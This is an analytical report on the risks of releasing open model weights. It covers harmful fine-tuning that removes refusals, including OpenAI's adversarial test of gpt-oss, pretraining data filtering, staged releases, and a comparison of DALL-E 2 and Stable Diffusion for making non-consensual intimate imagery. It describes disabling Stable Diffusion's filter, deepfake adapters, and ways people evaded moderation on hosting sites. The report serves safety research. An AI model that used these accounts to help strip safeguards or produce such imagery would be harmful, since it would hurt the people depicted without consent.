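A developer can train a model to resist tampering by repeatedly simulating harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, yet outside testers break them within several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues note that each method has used only a narrow class of attacks in training, so an attacker can try a different one. Defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

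The number of steps also doesn't reliably indicate how much an attack costs. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that withstands ten times as many steps may therefore add very little to the attacker's costs, unless the attacker also needs something scarcer than computing time.

### Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining

Fine-tuning easily brings back hidden knowledge because the knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read the hazardous material would be harder to corrupt. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much weapons-related biology the researchers had first removed from the text.

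Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the hazardous topics. Training documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether each remaining document was about a hazardous topic or only shared vocabulary with it. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

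The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, though the questions themselves are fairly harmless. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Outside biology, the filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common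 sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models, in the heaviest case by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which took 17 hours on two processors. They compared filtering with circuit breaking applied to an unfiltered model.

| Attack | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology text | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
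| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text | Resisted | Gave way quickly |
| Hazardous text supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The third row comes from a test in which models answered 1,000 questions with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if the information is easy to look up, a person could find it without a model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the information is harder to understand than to find.

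The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. They suspect that good training text is the scarce resource. The public test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has an expert's library could avoid most of that expense but would also need the model less.

These models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and they had no chatbot training. The experiment is good evidence that filtering makes this kind of knowledge much harder to restore than unlearning does. It is much weaker evidence about a model hundreds of times larger, which might infer some of the missing facts from general chemistry and biology.

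### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI needed to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological threat.

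*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took the role of an attacker. It assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Stating these assumptions is useful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

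The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks held up. They then made two specialised versions of it.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while working and gave it expert questions, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. The model improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3, which was rated below High, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than the open Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at correcting protocols.

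For cyberattacks, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where it had to chain many steps together. Without hints it scored zero, as did o3. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

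OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI also made the decision itself and had a commercial interest in a favourable answer.

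For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an older filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Once they had trained away both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered their data much more heavily, and facts that appear in many papers will mostly survive a halving. Casper and colleagues take the two studies' results together as a sign that the details of filtering matter, and complain that developers seldom publish how much they remove. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore worth little without tests like these.

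Few companies followed OpenAI's example at first. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines reported it that summer for its altered versions of Inkling. It also brought in four outside organisations to examine the original model, and found no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

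Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, so their conclusions depend on what others had already published, and that baseline changes quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if each release added little risk. Repeating the 2025 test on a 2026 model could therefore show low marginal risk but an alarming level of overall risk.

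### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by selling access first. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Until the weights are published, the developer keeps every server-side control and can learn things that in-house tests would miss.

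Thinking Machines describes how this might work. Selected defenders first use the model through an API to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Some of them then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, for example to build classifiers that detect abuse. Vetted safety researchers examine the weights directly. The public gets monitored access before the weights are released, so the developer can see what people try to do with the model.

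Hosted fine-tuning is the closest test of an open release, because customers can change the model's behaviour while the developer monitors them. Casper and colleagues say that a developer using it for this purpose would typically not restrict the training data. If the developer blocks harmful examples, abusers will disguise them, and the developer will learn less about what abusers will do with the weights. The developer therefore has to tolerate some misuse during the trial to measure it.

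In August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It also opened a public register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used them after release.

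Two weeks is long enough to warn the maintainers of important software and to find a serious fault in the model, but it is a short time for everyone who uses that software to install the repairs. Monitoring during those two weeks also misses some of the most dangerous users, since anyone planning a serious crime can avoid the logs by waiting for the weights. The staged process protects the public only if a bad result can stop the release. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in publication, but it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would halt the process.

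### If the model never learned the dangerous ability

Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data and publish the weights of any model that never learned the dangerous capability. Fine-tuning would then have nothing to uncover, and the developer would not need to trust the hosts. This works only if the harm depends on particular knowledge, a filter can recognise the documents that contain it, and the model cannot work it out or look it up.

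Biological weapons come closest to meeting these conditions. Thinking Machines argues that much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works, and that a model gets these from particular papers and cannot easily deduce them. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this for small models. Larger models may still be able to deduce the missing facts, and models connected to a search engine may be able to find them. A developer could check the first possibility by testing a large filtered model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

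The rule fails for harms that need no special knowledge, such as insults, harassment and fraudulent emails. When researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas filtering can simply keep it from learning a scientific fact. Stability AI tested filtering on images when it removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

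Coding is the hardest case because a programmer who can trace how a complicated program goes wrong already has much of what is needed to attack it, and a model with no understanding of security flaws would be poor at repairing them. In the gpt-oss test, most of the model's failures at hacking were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and extra training on hacking puzzles hardly helped. This suggests that a model that gets better at long programming tasks is likely to get better at hacking too.

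Reports differ on how GLM-5.3 acquired its cyber skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports the company's account that the skills were "emergent", appearing as it trained the model on longer and more varied software work. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts may be partly true, and measuring how much each explains would require a version of the model trained without the security exercises. Leaving such exercises out would be a sensible precaution for a developer that intends to publish its weights. But it is unknown how much hacking ability would remain, and buyers who want a model that programs well will want most of the skills that produce that ability.

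## DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion compared

Nobody has released one copy of a model, kept an identical copy private and compared the results. The closest comparison is between two image generators from 2022, OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2 (April) and Stability AI's open-weight Stable Diffusion (August). Both turn written descriptions into pictures, and both made near-photographic results much easier to get than earlier software had. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, judged Stable Diffusion comparable to DALL-E and other private systems.

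This section compares how the two models are used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), here meaning AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. Making NCII takes no specialist knowledge, and it happens often enough to be counted, unlike attempts to build a weapon.

### The safeguards in each release

OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that early users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, and that the company was about to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI meanwhile improved its text filters and tuned its automated detection, then opened a larger beta in July. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes filters that reject prompts and uploaded images that may break the rules, along with automated and human monitoring for misuse. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI aims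 to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* that the service also limited the number of images.

Stability AI ran a beta test, then published Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. The table follows the account by Kamachee and colleagues.

| Safeguard | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI filtered out sexual images | Many sexual images left in |
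| Testing before release | Internal tests and independent attackers | Beta test, with no reported attempt to produce NCII |
| Prompts | Filter for explicit requests and celebrity names | No filter in the release |
| Finished images | Filter on OpenAI's servers | Filter in the download, which the user can switch off |
| Users | Registration, a stated purpose and suspensions | No account needed to run a copy |
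| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install them |

Researchers later found prompts that got some sexual images past DALL-E 2's filters, but OpenAI could keep changing the service for all users. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes one such change, which made pictures of people more varied when a prompt like "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. That change was unrelated to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but OpenAI could tighten a filter in the same way.

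Stable Diffusion's filter looked only at finished images. It represents the picture as a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content, and compares this with stored vectors for a set of forbidden concepts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for an image vector x and a concept vector c is

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If it exceeds a threshold for any of the concepts, the filter replaces the picture with a black one.

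Stability AI had obscured how Stable Diffusion's safety filter worked and documented it poorly, so Rando and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it. They found that it was designed to block sexual content but not violence or gore, and that disturbing images easily got past it. They also complained that the secrecy kept other developers from understanding the filter's limits or improving it.

Anyone running a private copy of Stable Diffusion could turn off its filter with a trivial code change, and the model itself had no safeguard to take the filter's place. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or other safety measures in any of them.

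Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says that the company filters prompts and outputs in its hosted applications and APIs and may suspend users who break its rules.

### What happened after the releases

Early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly involved celebrities, because the model had been trained on many pictures of them. That changed within weeks, when researchers released DreamBooth in September 2022, which teaches an image generator what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Other techniques used the model to redraw part of an existing photograph. Hobbyists then trained versions of the model on pornography and built simple interfaces, and businesses turned the results into "nudifier" applications that need only an uploaded picture.

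Kamachee and colleagues collect several measures of what followed. The analysis company Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to the websites of 34 providers of non-consensual intimate imagery in September 2023. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though these include other offences, such as using AI to write grooming guides. These figures are evidence that the problem grew quickly after 2022, but they don't show which models were used, so linking the growth to Stable Diffusion requires other evidence.

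Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone succeeded in using DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people. This finding is limited because only OpenAI could search DALL-E 2's logs, whereas outsiders can count the altered versions of an open model on public websites. Still, people who make these images discuss their tools at length in public forums, and a reliable way of making them with DALL-E 2 would probably have come up there.

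A more serious problem is that from August 2022 nobody needed to get around DALL-E 2's filters, because Stable Diffusion was free and had a filter that anyone could turn off. DALL-E 2 had no such rival between April and August, but for most of that time OpenAI limited how many people could use it. Its filters therefore never faced the full demand that Stable Diffusion met, and we can't tell from the record whether they would have held up.

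### Counting the deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) provides the most detailed count of the tools. It covers versions of open image generators altered to depict an identifiable person, and it uses the term "deepfake models" for all of them, whether or not the intended pictures are sexual.

By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% of the models were adapters. The tag also covered people who were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

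The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They removed rarely used models, the original models, and unmodified copies of the originals, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| Base model | Versions examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
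| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |
| Both | 15,349 | 2,081 | 13.6% |

Of the 2,081 deepfake models, 96.4% depicted women. None of the descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

It is harder to tell how many of the models were for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. In the hand-labelled group, 257 models also met the researchers' test for sexual purpose, mostly because the subject had appeared in pornography. The researchers chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons. The 15 million downloads are therefore of tools for imitating someone's appearance, and an unknown share of them led to NCII, though each download can produce any number of pictures.

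Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44.3% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake models. According to guides, an adapter could be trained in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The timing suggests that a better open model can make the problem worse even when older ones have been available for two years. However, Civitai's growth and the spread of tutorials may explain part of the rise.

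During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes a closed image generator. The paper discloses this, and the researchers published the code they used to collect the models, so other people can check the counts.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have made any of these tools for DALL-E 2, because an adapter works only with the weights it modifies. Even an imperfect prompt filter can block most requests for a named celebrity. An adapter bypasses the filter by teaching the model a new face, which may belong to someone whose name is not on any filter's list. Preventing outsiders from making such adapters is the clearest advantage of private weights in this comparison, but it would disappear if the developer sold fine-tuning without checking the photographs customers uploaded.

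### From the tools to the images

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected archived threads from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), mainly with automated classifiers.

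They then used a commercial detector to guess which model had produced each item. They left out 2,363 photographs in which someone had altered only the clothing, because the detector is unreliable on those. Of the remaining images, it attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, a family of open-weight video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. General-purpose services with content restrictions appeared in only a small number of cases in the threads, sometimes with jailbreaks.

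This links open models to actual abuse much more directly than download counts do. But about 42% of the images came from neither Stable Diffusion nor Flux, and the forum may not be typical. The study could not cover private groups or images that customers made on paid nudification sites.

Of the items, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the abuse has moved into people's own social circles, which is plausible now that one photograph is enough. But part of the difference must come from where researchers looked, because an earlier study covered MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets.

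Making the images still took some skill or equipment. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests but could match only 22.6% of them to a reply containing the person requested. They think the true figure is higher because their software missed unclear faces. About a fifth of all the material came from 61 users who posted under names. On Civitai, one person had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Many people who want NCII evidently depend on a much smaller number who can make it, so even imperfect obstacles may prevent some abuse.

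### The filtered version of Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 differed in their training data as well as in who held the weights. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of links to web images. The collection included a lot of pornography, and in 2023 a researcher also found child sexual abuse material in it.

Within months, Stability AI used LAION's own filter to remove adult images from the training data for version 2, which it released in November 2022. The Decoder quoted founder Emad Mostaque's explanation to users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual.) A model trained on both can combine them. Mostaque also said that users could add sexual content back through fine-tuning, and that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

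Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai's results for each version using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the altered models that users had marked as sexual. Their search included SDXL, the successor that Stability AI released in July 2023.

| Version | Hits for the three terms | Sexual models | Sexual models for each other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
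| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The ratios in the last column show a smaller effect from filtering than the counts in the first two rows. Dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio gives the number of other models, which is about 75,700 for version 1 (37,075 / 0.49) and about 930 for version 2 (186 / 0.20). Version 1 had about 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, but it also had about 81 times as many other models. Users had largely ignored version 2. Relative to the number of other models, version 1 had only about two and a half times as many sexual models.

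The search hits suggest a larger effect. Version 1 had at least 1.6 hits for every altered model of any kind, about 14 times as many as version 2's 0.11. The same picture may appear under more than one search term, and Civitai's sexual pictures include cartoons and people who do not exist. Both estimates are rough measures of interest in sexual images, and neither counts NCII.

The filter's measured effect also depends on why people avoided version 2. Some users wrote on Reddit that the community had abandoned it because it could not make sexual pictures. If they were right, the general lack of interest was partly a result of the filter, and adjusting for that lack of interest understates the filter's effect. But Stability AI had also replaced the component that connects words to images. According to The Decoder, the old component came from OpenAI and could recognize the names of many celebrities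 and artists, while the new one recognized far fewer. Prompts for the style of a popular artist stopped working. This change gave people with no interest in pornography a reason to stay with version 1, and it would have made celebrity deepfakes harder to produce even without the filter.

SDXL adds a little evidence that removing sexual images from training data reduces sexual use. Sexual use rebounded with SDXL, and Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images. If so, use fell when the company removed the images and rose when it restored them, which would probably not be a coincidence. But SDXL's technical report does not describe how the company handled sexual images. Stability AI says it filters unsafe images out of versions it develops alone, without saying which versions those are or how much it removes.

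Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion both had open weights, so private weights cannot explain the difference. The comparison is evidence that a developer can make an open model much less useful for sexual images by choosing its training data. But Stability AI could not make people switch, because version 1 remained available and dissatisfied users kept using it. If the company had kept the weights private, it could have moved every customer to version 2 on the same day, though some might have left for a competitor.

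### Video models repeat the pattern

By 2025 open video generators could turn a single photograph into a short, realistic clip. To find out which ones people used for sexual videos, Kamachee and colleagues studied ten open-weight families, each with a general-purpose model that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They searched for the names on three general Reddit forums and three sexual ones, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each place, they divided a family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results, so a ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in the sexual results.

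| Where they searched | Wan 2.x, share of sexual results | Wan 2.x, share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 62.0% | 41.2% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.04 |

Wan was the leading open model on Civitai for sexual video and for every other kind of video. The ratio of 1.04 for finished videos means sexual use was barely out of proportion. Wan's prominence may be due more to its quality and popularity than to anything specific to pornography.

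The measure is also erratic for less popular models. LTX-Video had a ratio of 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 among models on Civitai. Since the main comparison includes only open models, it can't show whether open models are worse than closed ones. The 4chan study provides better evidence on that point, because its detector could attribute videos to closed services as well as open models, and it attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan.

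Alibaba said it had filtered sexual content from Wan's training data, which complicates any simple lesson from Stable Diffusion 2. Wan's technical report covers the filtering in one sentence, and the company did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' questions. The filter may have been weak. It may also have worked on the original model but been undone by fine-tuning, since Civitai carries thousands of adapters that improve video models or specialise them in sexual content. Wan can also generate video from a photograph of the victim, so the user doesn't need to train an adapter for each person.

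Some researchers have tried to make such fine-tuning harder. One unlearning method kept an image generator from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 training steps while still letting it learn from harmless pictures. The method's inventors reported that result themselves, and the language-model defences that outsiders later broke had also looked strong in their inventors' tests. Developers of video models have published little about such work. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of tests after fine-tuning or of a staged release in the reports for the ten families.

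### How much private weights explain

Arranging the 2022 models by training data and access shows why the original comparison is ambiguous.

| | Sexual images filtered out of training data | Sexual images left in |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | DALL-E 2 | No clear example from 2022 |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 differ both in whether their weights were private and in how their training data were filtered, so attributing the whole difference in abuse to private weights also counts the effect of OpenAI's training data. Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion 2 better isolates the effect of private weights, because both developers filtered their data. As far as anyone has documented, neither model became an important tool for NCII, which might suggest that private weights added little once the data were filtered.

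That conclusion is premature, because abusers had no reason to spend effort on Stable Diffusion 2 while version 1 was available. Nobody knows how much abuse a filtered open model would have attracted if it had been the best one on offer. Judging by Alibaba's Wan, it could have been a great deal, provided that Wan's filter was serious.

Neither DALL-E 2 nor Stable Diffusion combined private weights with a model that readily makes sexual images. A company with that combination would depend almost entirely on its server-side controls, and xAI's Grok, a later service of this kind, produced NCII in bulk. Because DALL-E 2's model didn't readily make sexual images, we can't tell from its record whether the filters on OpenAI's servers would have been enough alone.

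The two systems, both from 2022, differed in other ways too. OpenAI limited how many images people could make with DALL-E 2 and later charged for them, while Stable Diffusion users paid only for hardware and electricity. DALL-E 3 replaced DALL-E 2 as OpenAI's main image generator in 2023, whereas people have had years to find new uses for Stable Diffusion.

Some of these differences resulted from releasing the weights and should be counted as part of the effect of the release. The community tools largely belong here, because hobbyists needed the weights to write interfaces, train adapters and share them. So does Stable Diffusion's long life, since Stability AI couldn't retire the model. The difference in price is only partly a result of the release, because a company can also give away images from a private model, as OpenAI did at first. But it can't charge people for running a model on their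 own computers.

The two releases may not have been independent either. In its risk assessment for DALL-E 2, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, OpenAI warned that demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it even if the preview itself did no harm. If DALL-E 2 encouraged the makers or backers of open generators, some of the later abuse was an indirect consequence of a closed release. There is no good way to estimate how much, and work on Stable Diffusion's underlying method began before DALL-E 2 appeared.

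Even with these doubts, the evidence supports the claim that private weights kept outsiders from removing DALL-E 2's filters, training it to depict a chosen person, and keeping an old version. People did all three with Stable Diffusion, and adapters in particular became a standard tool for making deepfakes. The amount of resulting harm is much less certain, because training data, price and the availability of an easier alternative all affected it.

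The lesson also applies better to small models than to ones as large as Kimi K3, which most users have to use through a host. According to Cui and colleagues, running SDXL takes 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and running Wan 2.1 takes 24, which an enthusiast's home computer can provide. Even so, many people who want NCII rely on someone else's servers, through a nudification site or an online image generator, instead of installing the software.

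## How hosts of open image models have handled abuse

People can make sexual images on someone else's server only if its owner allows it. From 2023 to 2026, journalists and researchers repeatedly found that companies running or distributing open image models were hosting tools for making nonconsensual intimate images (NCII). The companies' responses are the best evidence of whether hosts take over the developer's role in preventing abuse.

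### Civitai's image generator and OctoML

Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion came out. Visitors can download models or run them on the website. In 2023, Civitai relied on OctoML, a company that specialised in running machine-learning models, to run the models for visitors. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* explains that OctoML generated pictures from users' prompts on AWS servers.

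In internal Slack messages, OctoML's staff expressed alarm about one model on Civitai, saying that some of its output "could be categorized as child pornography". The model was the third most downloaded on the site and was labelled a "pretty SFW model" (SFW means "safe for work"), according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023). Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML also knew people were making sexual images of real people without their consent.

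404 Media published the messages on 5 December 2023. Within days the two companies had added three filters.

| Filter | Company | What it did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity names | Civitai | Blocked prompts that combined certain names with sexual terms | Other celebrities' names still worked two days later |
| Protection of minors | Civitai | Steered the model away from drawing children when a prompt had a sexual theme | Civitai promised only to do this as far as the technology allowed |
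| Explicit images | OctoML | Blocked sexual pictures of any kind | Probably blocked harmless pictures too, according to Civitai |

The second filter was an embedding, a small file that changes what a model tends to draw. By the evening of 5 December, Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images. It came on only when the system detected a mature theme in the prompt, so that number gives some idea of how much sexual material OctoML's servers had been producing.

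Users could not switch off OctoML's filter, as they could the one that came with Stable Diffusion. The filter checked finished images, so it also covered every altered model on the site. When 404 Media asked the generator for an image of a nude woman, the site displayed a message that OctoML had blocked it. A host that had not developed the models therefore needed only a few days to filter the output of all of them.

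Civitai told users to complain to OctoML about that filter, and said it was looking for another provider "who believes in the open source way". OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, but by Saturday 9 December it had ended the relationship. That morning Civitai told users that it had found a possible replacement and that explicit images could be back the next day.

Losing its host does not seem to have slowed Civitai's growth. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that users posted an average of 864 images a day in January 2023 and nearly 179,000 a day by the end of December 2024, and that pornographic images increased disproportionately. People had made some of the images on their own computers, so the figures don't show how much explicit generation returned to the website.

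Civitai also ran a marketplace in which users offered payment for a particular image or model. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these "bounties", posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323 (6.7%) were for depictions of real people. In 24 of those, the customer attached example pictures that Civitai rated as adult, although its rules prohibited explicit deepfakes.

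Those ratings show that Civitai had some of the means to enforce its rules. According to Wagner and Cetinic, it rated pictures using Amazon's image-recognition service, open-source classifiers and human reviewers. Ghosh and colleagues identified requests about real people by having a language model read the requests and then checking the results by hand. Civitai could have combined the two methods to find explicit requests about real people, at least when the customer named the person.

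Like OctoML, OpenDream left an image generator poorly supervised. Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) found that people had used the site to make CSAM for months, and that the images stayed on its public pages with no apparent moderation.

### The ban on models of real people

Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz, so it needs a payment processor. Pressure from processors first led Civitai to ban depictions of incest and several fetishes. At the same time, it stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

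Civitai went much further on 22 May 2025, announcing in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, even if the content was innocent. It said it had to finish within the week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that the president had signed that week.

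Civitai's explanation that payment processors were behind the change is credible, partly because a competitor gave the same one, though Civitai had an obvious reason to blame outsiders for a change that many of its users would hate. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also citing payment processors. The new laws may have worried the processors as well as Civitai, so the two causes are hard to separate, but the one-week deadline came from the payment talks.

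Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under its ban. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, at least for a time.

Users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them names like "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website let people look up a model by its old name or address and linked to the new copy.

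About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one other site within two months. More probably survived, because the archivists were still uploading and many people already had private copies. But a copy under a false name is less useful than the original on Civitai, where people could find a model by searching for a celebrity and run it on the website. The archive was therefore probably more useful to experienced users than to newcomers.

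Nobody has measured how much NCII people made before and after the ban. Cui and colleagues began their 4chan study eight months after the ban and attributed more than half of the still images they analysed to Stable Diffusion or Flux. The ban did not stop people making NCII, but without an earlier count from the same forum, we can't tell whether it reduced the amount.

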